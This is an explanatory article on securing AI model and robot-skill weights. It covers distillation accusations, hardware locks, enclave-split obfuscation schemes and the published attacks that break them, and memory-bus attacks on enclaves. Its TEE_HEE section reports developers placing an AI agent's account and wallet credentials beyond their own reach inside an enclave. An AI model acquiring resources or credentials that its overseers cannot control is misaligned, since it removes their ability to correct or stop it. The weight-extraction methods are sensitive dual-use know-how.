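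Under SL4's stricter rules, the laboratory bans phones, laptops and memory sticks from the area around the machines, and removes the machines' unneeded ports or fills them with epoxy. Guards and electronic systems prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval.

Redwood Research describes a data centre with thick concrete walls, a metal shield against radio signals and a single entrance. People may leave only after a search and a scan, and nothing else may leave, so a broken disk would have to stay inside. Staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Redwood Research concedes that someone might get a non-metallic storage device past the scanners. The design would also be expensive, though a data centre that needs few maintenance visits could reduce the cost.

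Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but not those in use on a running server. Enclaves on AI chips could help, although RAND warned in 2024 that those on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. Laboratories have good reasons to move weights between buildings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the standard's bandwidth limits, so a thief could not read the weights without the key.

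If the weights leak, a watermark could help trace them. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model that recorded where and when the copy originated. They recovered the label after further training, but did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

### Distillation

Someone can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but a bandwidth cap doesn't prevent it because the cap is meant to let answers through.

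In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the answers averaged 1,000 words, 16 million of them would take up about 96 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the example model's weights.

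OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies earlier that month in a memo to a US House committee. CNN asked the three companies Anthropic had named for comment. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, includes no reply from any of them and reports that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's claims.

On September 8, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic separately attributed such campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported on September 30 in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

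Anthropic's figures are specific, but they come from a competitor that also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. The company can see the requests it receives, but it has to infer what the senders did with the answers. It points to very many repetitive prompts about particular skills, which would make sense for training a model but not for ordinary use. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't show how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

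A distilled model has its own weights and may differ from the original in size and design, so it isn't a second working copy. It learns only from the answers its developer collected, and Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original. Its developer also needs enough chips to train it, whereas someone with stolen weights only needs enough to run them. Anthropic warns that the imitation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Watermarking the original's weights or locking them to one device doesn't restrict a distilled model, because its developer never handles those weights.

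The laboratory therefore has to look for distillation in its customers' behaviour. For SL3, RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model and looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Limits on single accounts would have caught little of the activity Anthropic described. One network allegedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic, according to Tom's Hardware. Across all three companies, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

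## Encrypted skills and weights tied to one device

An AI laboratory can keep its weights inside a data centre, but a company that sells robot skills through a shop such as Unitree's UniStore has to give the skills to its customers. Encrypting a skill before delivery doesn't prevent copying, because the buyer controls the robot that decrypts it.

Suppose a small studio spends $50,000 developing a boxing skill and sells it for $25 a copy. It needs 2,000 buyers to cover its costs, but a single buyer who extracts the weights and posts them online could supply everyone else for free. The lock therefore has to withstand the most skilled buyer. A separate key for each robot would have limited the damage from Unitree's Bluetooth flaw, but it would protect the studio much less, because weights decrypted on one G1 will run on every other G1.

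Researchers have tried to make extracted weights useless, either by tying them to a particular chip or by keeping a small but essential part of the calculation inside an enclave.

### Weights that need a particular chip

Clifford and colleagues distinguish soft locks from hard locks. A model with a soft lock still runs on other hardware, but slowly or inaccurately. A model with a hard lock does no better than random guessing without the right hardware.

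One of their soft locks relies on pruning, which sets a model's less important weights to zero so that a chip built to skip zeros can run it faster. Only some AI chips can do this. The researchers briefly retrain the model to minimise this sum:

error in the authorised form + λ × (ε − error in the unauthorised form)²

The first term keeps the model accurate at the authorised degree of pruning. The squared term pushes its error at another degree of pruning towards a target, ε, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers set ε to 5, higher than the error of about 2.3 that random guessing among ten categories gives on the usual measure. One image-recognition model scored 94% in its authorised form but 10%, the same as random guessing, with half its weights pruned.

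A related lock uses quantisation, which rounds the weights to a coarser number format that only some chips support. The lock worked when the authorised format was more precise than the unauthorised one, but failed between two 8-bit formats. In that case, a model's accuracy fell from about 88% to 47% even in the authorised format, and was only slightly lower in the unauthorised one.

A thief can often remove a soft lock. Some locked models regained most of their accuracy after about five rounds of retraining, although this requires suitable training data. In some cases, adding a little random noise to the weights recovered much of the accuracy. The thief can also restore accuracy by imitating the authorised hardware in software, but this made a language model with 2.7 billion parameters about half as fast. A similar slowdown would probably make a robot lose a boxing match, but a chatbot would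 still be usable.

In a hard lock, the device decrypts the weights with a key called a fingerprint, which is a number it measures from its own chip. Clifford and colleagues propose three kinds of fingerprint. A clock fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. A finite-precision fingerprint comes from tiny rounding errors a chip makes in a long calculation. The third kind comes from a PUF, the accidental pattern in which a chip's memory powers up.

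| Lock | Type | On other hardware | Cost of removing it without the right chip | Burden on the legitimate user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Soft | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to retraining for a new task | Small |
| Quantisation | Soft | Slower or less accurate | Moderate, similar to retraining for a new task | Small |
| Clock fingerprint | Hard | Random guessing | High | Moderate |
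| Finite-precision fingerprint | Hard | Random guessing | High | Moderate |
| PUF | Hard | Random guessing | Infeasible | Small |

In 2020, Chakraborty and two colleagues proposed an earlier scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). As Clifford and colleagues describe it, the training calculations depend on a secret key, so the finished weights work properly only on a chip that holds the same key. For example, each bit of the key could decide whether one artificial neuron reverses the sign of its output. The network would adapt to these reversals during training. On an ordinary chip, which reverses nothing, roughly half the neurons would then give outputs with the wrong sign.

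HPNN's advantage is that the weights never have to exist in a form that works without the key. But it needs a specially made chip, and every chip that runs the same weights must hold the same key. Unless the seller prepares a separate version for each robot, a thief who extracts the key from one chip can use the skill anywhere, as with the key that Unitree's robots shared.

### Guessing the fingerprint

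A fingerprint of b bits has 2^b possible values. The clock fingerprint is a 20-bit number, so an attacker has to try at most:

2^20 = 1,048,576 values

In Clifford and colleagues' test on a small image-recognition model, each guess took 0.3 seconds of processor time with ordinary encryption. Trying every possible value would take 3.6 days on one processor, or less than an hour on 100.

The researchers also found a way to make each guess take longer. A model's weights usually cluster around zero, but decrypting them with the wrong key gives numbers spread evenly over the whole range, so an attacker can reject a wrong guess without running the model. To prevent this, the researchers transform the weights before encryption so that they too are evenly spread, and reverse the transformation after decryption. A wrong key then also produces plausible-looking weights, so the attacker has to test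 the model on real data after every guess. This raised the time per guess to 1.3 seconds, so trying all the values on one processor would take 16 days. The added time should be greater for bigger models, which take longer to test, but an attacker with a rented cluster could still run a million tests of a small robot skill.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A million computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 10 million billion years to try them all. The PUF fingerprint provides more than 256 bits, which is more than enough for such a key.

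A thief may be able to get a clock fingerprint without guessing, by buying or renting a graphics card of the right type and measuring it. Of the eight cards in the main comparison, two pairs gave identical readings because the cards in each pair use the same chip. This makes the clock fingerprint nearly useless for a skill shop, since robots of the same model presumably have the same chips. The finite-precision fingerprint is also the same on different chips of one model. It changes with the version of the AI software too, so an update could stop a paying customer's skills from working.

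Of the three, only the PUF can distinguish individual robots with enough possible values to prevent guessing. But using a graphics chip's memory as a PUF requires firmware support that is missing, according to a 2025 summary by Clifford and colleagues. The seller also has to know that a key comes from a robot. Otherwise, a buyer could create a key pair on a laptop, send the seller the public key and decrypt the skill on the laptop. The robot's manufacturer could prevent this by signing the public key of every robot it makes.

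Clifford and colleagues did not design their locks to stop someone who has the authorised hardware, as the buyer of a robot skill does by definition. They also leave sophisticated side-channel attacks out of scope. These attacks infer secrets from by-products of a calculation, such as its timing or power use. To protect against stronger attackers, they suggest combining their locks with enclaves.

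### Splitting the work with an enclave

The simplest way to use an enclave would be to run the whole model inside it, but many enclaves are too small. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 128 megabytes as typical for Intel's enclaves on personal computers and 16 to 64 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone, an enclave technology for mobile chips. A single table of weights from the language model LLaMA-3 8B takes up 224 megabytes in the form the enclave needs for its calculations. Enclaves on servers can hold many gigabytes, but their processors are much slower than a graphics chip at multiplying large tables of numbers.

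Designers have therefore split the work. The graphics chip does the heavy multiplication with disguised weights, while the enclave holds the secret needed to use them and does the lighter steps. A common disguise is to shuffle the weights. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

| Row | True weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 3 |

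To run the layer, a chip multiplies each input by its row and adds up the results. With the inputs (1, 2, 3), the true weights give:

1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) + 3 × (4, 0) = (14, 7)

Someone who runs the same inputs through the shuffled weights gets (8, 11), which is wrong. The enclave knows that the third row has moved to the top, so it sends the inputs in the order (3, 1, 2), and the graphics chip gets the right answer:

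3 × (4, 0) + 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (14, 7)

Three rows have only six possible orders, but the table from LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 rows, so nobody could try every order.

The owner of the machine can watch everything that passes between the enclave and the graphics chip. If the inputs went into the enclave as (1, 2, 3) and came out as (3, 1, 2), the owner would know how they had been shuffled. The enclave therefore adds random numbers, called noise, before shuffling. With the noise (5, 1, 2), the inputs become (6, 3, 5), and the enclave sends them as (5, 6, 3). The graphics chip returns (32, 15). The noise alone would have produced (18, 8), which the enclave subtracts to get (14, 7).

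However, the enclave needs the output the layer would produce from the noise alone. Computing this takes as much multiplication as running the layer itself, which is the work the enclave was meant to hand over.

### Reusing the noise

One shortcut is to prepare a few noise patterns in advance, perhaps ten, and store the result that each produces. For every new input, the enclave multiplies the patterns by fresh random numbers and adds them together. It can then combine the stored results in the same way to find the effect of this mixture with very little computation.

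Saini and colleagues showed how this shortcut lets an attacker recover the secret order. Suppose the enclave in the small example has only one noise pattern, (5, 1, 2), which it multiplies by a new random number each time. The attacker first sends zeros. The enclave adds noise, shuffles the result and returns a multiple of (2, 5, 1), so the attacker learns the shuffled pattern. Next, the attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 16, 3). Three times the shuffled pattern is (6, 15, 3), and the extra 1 is in second place, so the first row must have moved there. Repeating this for the other rows reveals the whole order.

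With ten patterns, the attacker needs at least ten samples of pure noise to filter it out, then one query for each row. The researchers tested the attack on simulations of a scheme called TransLinkGuard with precomputed noise. They argue that the scheme would need to precompute its noise to run large models at a usable speed.

| Model | Queries per layer | Time to recover one layer's secret order |
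|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, so the whole model would take a little over three hours at this rate. These times come from a single-threaded program, which an attacker could speed up. The recovered copy scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It also produced 240 words or word fragments a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer had to wait for the enclave.

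Adding more noise patterns only delays the attack, since the time it takes grows in proportion to their number. Using a random selection of the patterns for each input doesn't stop it either. Fresh noise would stop it, but the enclave would then have to do the full multiplication. On a real Intel enclave, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to begin answering a short prompt with fresh noise and 3.6 seconds with the shortcut.

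The same shortcut weakens a defence against tampering. In a scheme called Soter, the enclave checks the graphics chip by mixing test inputs, whose correct results are known in advance, with the real ones. It makes these tests from ten stored patterns. In a simulation, Saini and colleagues learned to recognise the tests. An attacker could then return correct results for the tests and falsify everything else. This could let an attacker change a robot's movements without the enclave detecting it.

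### The break of ArrowCloak

Many companies make their models by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on their own data. This usually changes the weights only slightly, so a thief can compare the disguised weights with the public ones. Each column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling the columns changes an arrow's place in the list and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used this to match disguised columns with public ones and break several schemes. They also proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which changes each arrow's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow.

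ArrowCloak lasted about a year before *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed how to break it. All the columns share one secret arrow, so its direction stands out across the table as a whole. The attack finds this direction with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that identifies the directions in which a table's columns vary most. It removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns, then finds the best one-to-one match between them. Finally, it estimates how much ArrowCloak scaled and bent each column and undoes the change.

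The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the secret order in six tests on models that classify images and text, outline objects in medical images, or generate pictures. On BERT-base, a small language model, it took 11.5 seconds. The recovered classification models gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attacker needs only the disguised weights and the public model, so someone who copied a robot's storage could carry out the attack without the robot.

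The attack depends on having the right public model. When Liu and colleagues compared a disguised version of GPT-2 with an independently trained model of the same design, they recovered only 0.09% of the order. A studio that trained a skill from scratch would therefore be safe from this attack, but training from scratch costs much more than fine-tuning. The attack on reused noise also works without a public model.

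Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem behind much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that Wang's team showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can be rewritten in a similar form. This doesn't prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break, because easy problems can also be written in the form of hard ones.

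### What the disguises have in common

Zhou, Li and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the disguises in seven published schemes use only four basic operations. A scheme can shuffle the columns, scale them, change a small number of individual weights, or add a low-rank mask, which is a table built from a few shared patterns like ArrowCloak's secret arrow. They also proved that any combination of these operations reduces to one of each. Two shuffles, for example, amount to a single shuffle. A designer therefore gains little by stacking more of them.

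Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the schemes and a combination of all four operations. They assumed the attacker knew the public model and had at most 1% as much labelled data as the original training set. The table gives average accuracy over ten model-task pairs.

| Scheme | How it disguises the weights | Accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 90.5% |
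| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Shuffles, scales and adds a low-rank mask | 90.3% |
| All four operations | All of the above | 90.0% |
| No disguise | None | 91.1% |
| Thief has no weights, only the public model and the data | Not applicable | 62.5% |

The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading language model has, but a plausible number for a robot. The disguises gave almost no protection against a buyer with the right skills.

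Zhou and colleagues found that an enclave can help an attacker by regularly changing the secret order and masks. Each change produces another disguised version of the same weights, and whatever stays constant between versions must belong to the weights themselves. Their attack on the full combination needs at least four versions, which a robot's owner could collect just by leaving it running.

### Which defences survive

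Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that blends columns together, and rows together, instead of only moving and scaling them. Against their own attack, it reduced the average accuracy of the stolen models to 62.2%, about what a thief could achieve without the weights. Its running time was similar to ArrowCloak's. But it still leaked some information. On one task, the stolen model scored 67%, compared with 51% for a thief who had no weights.

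They tested this disguise only against an attack designed for older schemes, and they explicitly don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also stopped the best attack known when it appeared. A seller should treat the new disguise as unbroken so far, and probably shouldn't rely on it for a skill that has to earn money for several years.

A designer could also strengthen ArrowCloak's low-rank mask, which adds multiples of one secret vector, by using many vectors. With 512 of them on BERT-base, the model Liu and colleagues recovered agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs in a test with two possible answers, no better than chance. But the enclave would then have to do about as much arithmetic as if it ran all the protected layers itself. Fresh noise has the same drawback. So far, secure disguises have required roughly as much computation as doing the work inside the enclave, though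 these results don't prove that a secure disguise requiring less is impossible.

Splitting may also be too slow for a moving robot. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT-base took 923 milliseconds under ArrowCloak. The graphics chip took about 6 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest went to moving data and undoing the disguise. The enclave ran its program in Python, so a finished product could be much faster. But a robot that corrects its balance 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds for each correction.

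An enclave can run the whole of a small skill, so the readable weights never leave it. A skill network with one million four-byte parameters takes up 4 megabytes, which fits in even the smallest enclave that Saini and colleagues list. The enclave in their tests took about 70 milliseconds for a table of 59 million weights, so it would need little more than a millisecond for this skill. A robot's processor would probably be slower than their server, but there is time to spare. The manufacturer must let skill sellers use the robot's enclave, and the enclave itself must be sound, which all the studies of these disguises also assume.

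A skill that also has to understand speech and recognise objects may need billions of parameters. The best option would then be a graphics chip with its own enclave. Nvidia sells these for servers, but few ordinary devices have them yet. Until robots have them, the seller may have to keep the model on its own servers.

### Encrypted add-on skills

Many developers adapt a large base model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. A robot could hold one base model and download a separate adapter for each skill, so the seller wouldn't have to deliver a complete model every time. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Samsung, describes a way to protect the base model and the adapters together.

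LoREnc removes a small but important part of each table of weights in the base model. If W is the original table and L is the part removed, the device receives only W − L. Without L, the base model produces nonsense. The seller adds L to every authorised adapter, then splits the result into an encrypted adapter, which the device stores openly, and a key, which it keeps in an enclave. When all the pieces come together, L cancels out:

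(W − L) + (adapter + L) = W + adapter

The skill therefore works as before, apart from tiny rounding errors. The encryption requires no retraining or access to the original training data. On a commercial smartphone, it increased the running time of one part of an image generator by 0.22%, from 0.462 to 0.463 seconds.

Without the key, the image generator produced unrecognisable pictures, and GPT-2 repeated the same word over and over. Ahn and colleagues tried to repair the image generator by retraining it. They scored how well its pictures matched their descriptions, and the original model scored 0.267 while the locked one scored 0.118. Retraining on 1,000 examples raised the locked model's score to 0.159, and retraining on 100,000 raised it to 0.231. They describe this as far below the original, but it recovers about three quarters of the loss. With an older scheme, NNSplitter, 1,000 examples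 were enough to restore the full score.

LoREnc looks useful against someone who copies the files from a robot's storage. It is less convincing against the robot's owner, because every calculation needs the key. If the graphics chip uses the key directly, the owner may be able to read it from the chip's memory and add the pieces together, which would reveal the working skill but not the original base model. If the enclave does its share of the calculation and returns the result unprotected, the owner can record its inputs and outputs. The enclave's share in each layer is a fixed table of weights, so the owner could work it out by recording about as many different input vectors as the layer has input values, often a few thousand.

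Ahn and colleagues exclude leaked keys and physical side-channel attacks from their scope, and they tested only image and text models. An error that blurs a picture might make a robot fall over, so a partly repaired robot skill could be worth less to a thief than a partly repaired image generator, but this would need to be tested on a robot.

### What the robot's owner can still copy

A studio choosing among these methods has to consider both a thief who has copied the robot's storage and a customer who has the robot at home.

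| Method | Thief with only the files | Owner of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Soft lock | Can run the skill more slowly or retrain it | Can do the same |
| Clock fingerprint | Can measure the same type of chip or guess the value | Has the right chip |
| PUF key | Cannot open the skill | Can look for the readable weights in memory |
| Published weight disguises | Can undo some of them with the public base model | Can recover a nearly perfect copy |
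| LoREnc | Can repair the model partly by retraining | May be able to obtain the key or work out the missing part |
| Whole skill in an enclave | Cannot open the skill | Has to break the enclave or imitate the skill |

With the PUF key, no amount of computing power will open the files without the robot. This would stop customers from passing downloaded files to their friends, which may be enough for a $25 skill. It does little against a professional who resells other people's skills and can buy one robot and extract every skill on it. Only the enclave makes that extraction much harder, and only until someone finds an affordable way to open it.

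Even a perfect enclave has to send commands to the motors. The owner can record the joint positions while the robot dances and replay them on another robot of the same model. If the dance is the same every time, the recording may be nearly as good as the skill itself, although the second robot would still need its own software to balance. Boxing is harder to copy because the robot has to react to its opponent. The owner would need recordings of many fights to train an imitation, as in the distillation of language models, and the result would probably be a worse boxer.

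## An AI agent that held its own passwords in protected hardware

In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, part of the blockchain research company Flashbots, used an enclave to keep a chatbot's passwords from themselves. The chatbot, TEE_HEE, had an account on the social network X and a wallet for ether, a digital currency. The developers set it up so that only the program inside the enclave could use either. Phala, which runs a cloud service based on enclaves, dates the launch to the afternoon of October 29.

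### Why the developers wanted to be locked out

A few months earlier, the artist Andy Ayrey had launched a chatbot called Truth Terminal on X. According to *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), the chatbot obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its fans launched a coin that later reached a speculative value of $1 billion. The paper describes Truth Terminal as running its own account, but Nous Research cites it as an example of an agent that needs a human to paste its answers into X. Followers could not tell which description was correct, because a post typed by a human looks the same as one written by a model.

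Developers can promise not to interfere with an AI agent's account, but they can't prove that they have forgotten its password. TEE_HEE's developers therefore wanted an account whose password they had never known.

Hu and colleagues interviewed people who build agents that hold their own keys. The builders' motives included privacy, resistance to censorship and a wish to avoid central control. The researchers also warn that language models make mistakes, which could do more harm if the model is locked inside an enclave without a kill switch.

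### The handover

The wallet was easy, because the program generated the private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. The X account was harder because the developers had opened it themselves, and because X offers several ways into an account besides its password. The program closed them off as follows:

1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that lets people open accounts without any recovery option. The program logged in through a browser running inside the enclave, checked that no recovery option existed, and replaced the password with one it had generated.
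2. It logged in to X and set a new password there too.
3. It made the Cock.li address the contact address for the X account and deleted any linked phone number.
4. It disconnected all other apps and ended every open session, including the developers' own.
5. The enclave issued an attestation containing the name of the X account.
6. The program obtained an access token from X, which let it read and post without using the website. From then on, it posted every 30 minutes.

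The email account had to come first because anyone who can read the email for an X account can request a password reset. If the program had left the developers' email address on the X account, the developers could have taken the account back within minutes. The other apps mattered because each may hold its own access token, which can keep working after the password changes.

These steps locked out the developers but not the companies involved. X can suspend any account or give it to someone else, and whoever runs a mail server can usually get into the mailboxes on it. The developers could have avoided the email problem by running a mail server inside the enclave, but they chose Cock.li, partly because its password page was easy to automate.

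### What an outsider could check

TEE_HEE ran on Intel's TDX, a type of enclave that protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Such an enclave issues a signed record, which Intel calls a quote. Nous Research lists four fields in the quote as the most important.

| Field | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | A hash of the virtual machine's software and start-up settings | Build the published code, compute its hash and compare the two |
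| Report data | Text chosen by the program, here the name of the X account | See which account the quote is about |
| Hardware configuration | Whether the machine's firmware is a version known to be secure | Reject a machine with known flaws |
| Signature chain | Signatures that lead back to Intel's public key | Confirm that a genuine Intel processor produced the quote |

Each field proves little without the others. Anyone could write a program that puts TEE_HEE's account name in the report data. The launch measurement shows that the quote came from the published code instead, and outsiders can read that code to check that it requests a quote with that name only after changing the passwords. But anyone can compute the hash of published code, so the measurement proves nothing without the signature chain.

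Comparing two hashes takes seconds, but it shows only that the machine started the published program. Somebody still has to read the program to find out whether it has a back door. The developers' post made this harder than necessary because it had "TODO" in three places where it should have linked to the attestation and the software images, though it did link to the code and the measurement at the end.

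The enclave issued its quote at the handover, so the quote is only indirect evidence of what happened later. The virtual machine had no administrator login or remote access, and an administrator could only stop it. Someone who had checked the code could therefore infer that the same program was still in control the next day.

### The limits its makers admitted

The program, its memory and its credentials were inside the enclave, but the language model that wrote the posts was not. The program sent requests to OpenRouter, which forwards them to models run by various companies. Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. An OpenRouter employee could have made TEE_HEE post anything without knowing its password, and the attestation would have remained valid. Hu and colleagues point out that a model provider can also stop an agent immediately by banning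 its account. The developers could have protected the model too by running an open one on a chip with its own enclave, such as Nvidia's H100, but that would have cost much more than sending requests to OpenRouter.

Seven days after the launch, the program printed the account's credentials in a log that the developers could read, so they could recover the account or give it to another AI. This was a sensible precaution, because a bug could otherwise have made the account permanently unusable. Hu and colleagues also recommend flexible fail-safes for such agents. But because the developers could then post as TEE_HEE, the attestation is evidence only for posts up to about November 5, 2024. A follower who checked the attestation quote a month later would still have found nothing wrong. The post describes no such release for the wallet's key.

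The developers could also stop the agent at any time by unplugging the single machine it ran on. The enclave could not control how other people used the agent's name. According to Phala, a coin called $TEE appeared that neither TEE_HEE nor its makers had created.

### Does exclusive ownership need hardware?

Nous Research argues in a post that an AI can have exclusive ownership of an account only through physical hardware such as an enclave. It says the purely mathematical methods of homomorphic encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation cannot provide such ownership.

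The argument is convincing for homomorphic encryption, because X requires a readable password. Someone with the decryption key would have to decrypt the password and could then log in. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a fact about a secret without revealing it, but they have a similar problem, because whoever makes the proof has to know the secret.

The claim is too strong for multi-party computation, because people who split a key among several machines can also ensure that nobody can use it alone. They might secretly collude, which is presumably why the developers rejected this method. But an enclave also depends on people behaving well, since Intel has to protect its signing keys and everyone with access to the machine has to not open it. An agent's followers have to decide which group they trust more.

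The developers define true property as what its owner can independently defend. TEE_HEE did not meet this standard because it could not defend the machine it ran on. It had exclusive control only as long as nobody found a way to look inside the enclave.

The post also mentions a simpler approach, in which the agent signs every message with its private key and followers ignore any message without a valid signature. X could still delete the agent's posts, but neither X nor the developers could forge new ones. The X password would no longer need protection, though the private key would still have to stay in the enclave.

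### Watching the wires between processor and memory

On October 28, 2025, one day short of a year after TEE_HEE's launch, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed a cheap way to extract secrets from this kind of enclave. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, showed that the attack worked on the latest server enclaves from both Intel and AMD.

A processor keeps most of its data on separate memory modules. An enclave encrypts its data before sending it there, so someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory should see only meaningless numbers. In TEE.fail, the attacker taps them with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the circuit board.

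The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times. Suppose a program stores a yes or a no at one address every day, and the interposer records these four values:

7F, 7F, C2, 7F

An observer who knows that the first answer was yes can tell that the other three are yes, no and yes. The observer now knows which encrypted text stands for which answer, without having broken the encryption or learned its key.

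A private key can leak in the same way. Programs that sign messages often process a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching a prepared value from a table for each group of bits. If each group has 4 bits, the table has only 16 values. A 256-bit secret number has 64 such groups, so an observer with a dictionary of the 16 ciphertexts has to recognise 64 of them, rather than guess among 2^256 possible numbers. Careful programmers make signing take the same time whatever the secret is, but this doesn't help against someone who can recognise the values. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key by observing only one signing operation.

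Two similar attacks had appeared earlier that autumn, but they worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, by much of the same team, also recorded ciphertext. It extracted attestation keys from SGX, an Intel enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In Battering RAM, the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. It worked on both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, said the hardware cost less than 50 euros. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity, letting an attacker change the data.

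TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from other software on the server, but it doesn't hide the ciphertext on the wires.

Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts for the equipment and assembled it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The attack is quick enough to carry out during a technician's visit, though published estimates of its length vary. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview, gives about 15 minutes,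 while a news report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three.

### One key and any number of false enclaves

An attacker who opens one server can read its secrets. With the server's attestation key, the attacker can also sign any quote on any computer, without the interposer, including quotes for enclaves that do not exist. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys, which let them certify attestation keys of their own. They forged a quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust, according to the 2026 overview.

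To fake an agent like TEE_HEE, a developer would put the hash of the published code in the launch measurement, add the name of the X account, and sign the quote with the stolen key. All four fields would pass an outsider's checks, even though the developer had known the password all along. TEE_HEE ran on Dstack, a framework for running ordinary programs inside TDX, and Chuang and colleagues could break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on it. TEE_HEE's seven days had ended almost a year earlier, so the attack matters more for later agents that make the same claim.

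A single break can also expose a whole network. Secret, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, keeps its users' data confidential with a master key shared by all its validators, the computers that process transactions, inside their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted one validator's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key. They could instead have used a false quote to join the network. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could see other people's transactions and trade ahead of them without detection.

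The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, although the researchers never opened an Nvidia chip. An AI chip with an enclave works with a processor that has its own enclave, and a customer has to check both. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own. Their workload then passed the check while running unprotected. If a company relied on such a check before releasing the key to its model, the server's owner could read the weights. This also makes server chips with enclaves a weaker option for companies that sell robot skills.

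A forger can't hide which processor a stolen key came from. The certificate Intel issues for each processor's key contains an identification number unique to that processor, so every quote signed with the key carries that number. Intel can revoke the certificate once somebody notices the theft, but a careful thief would give them little reason to suspect one.

### "Out of scope"

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that when an attacker has physical access, its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It noted that it had published these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. Its position did not change after TEE.fail. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*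 (2025) because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

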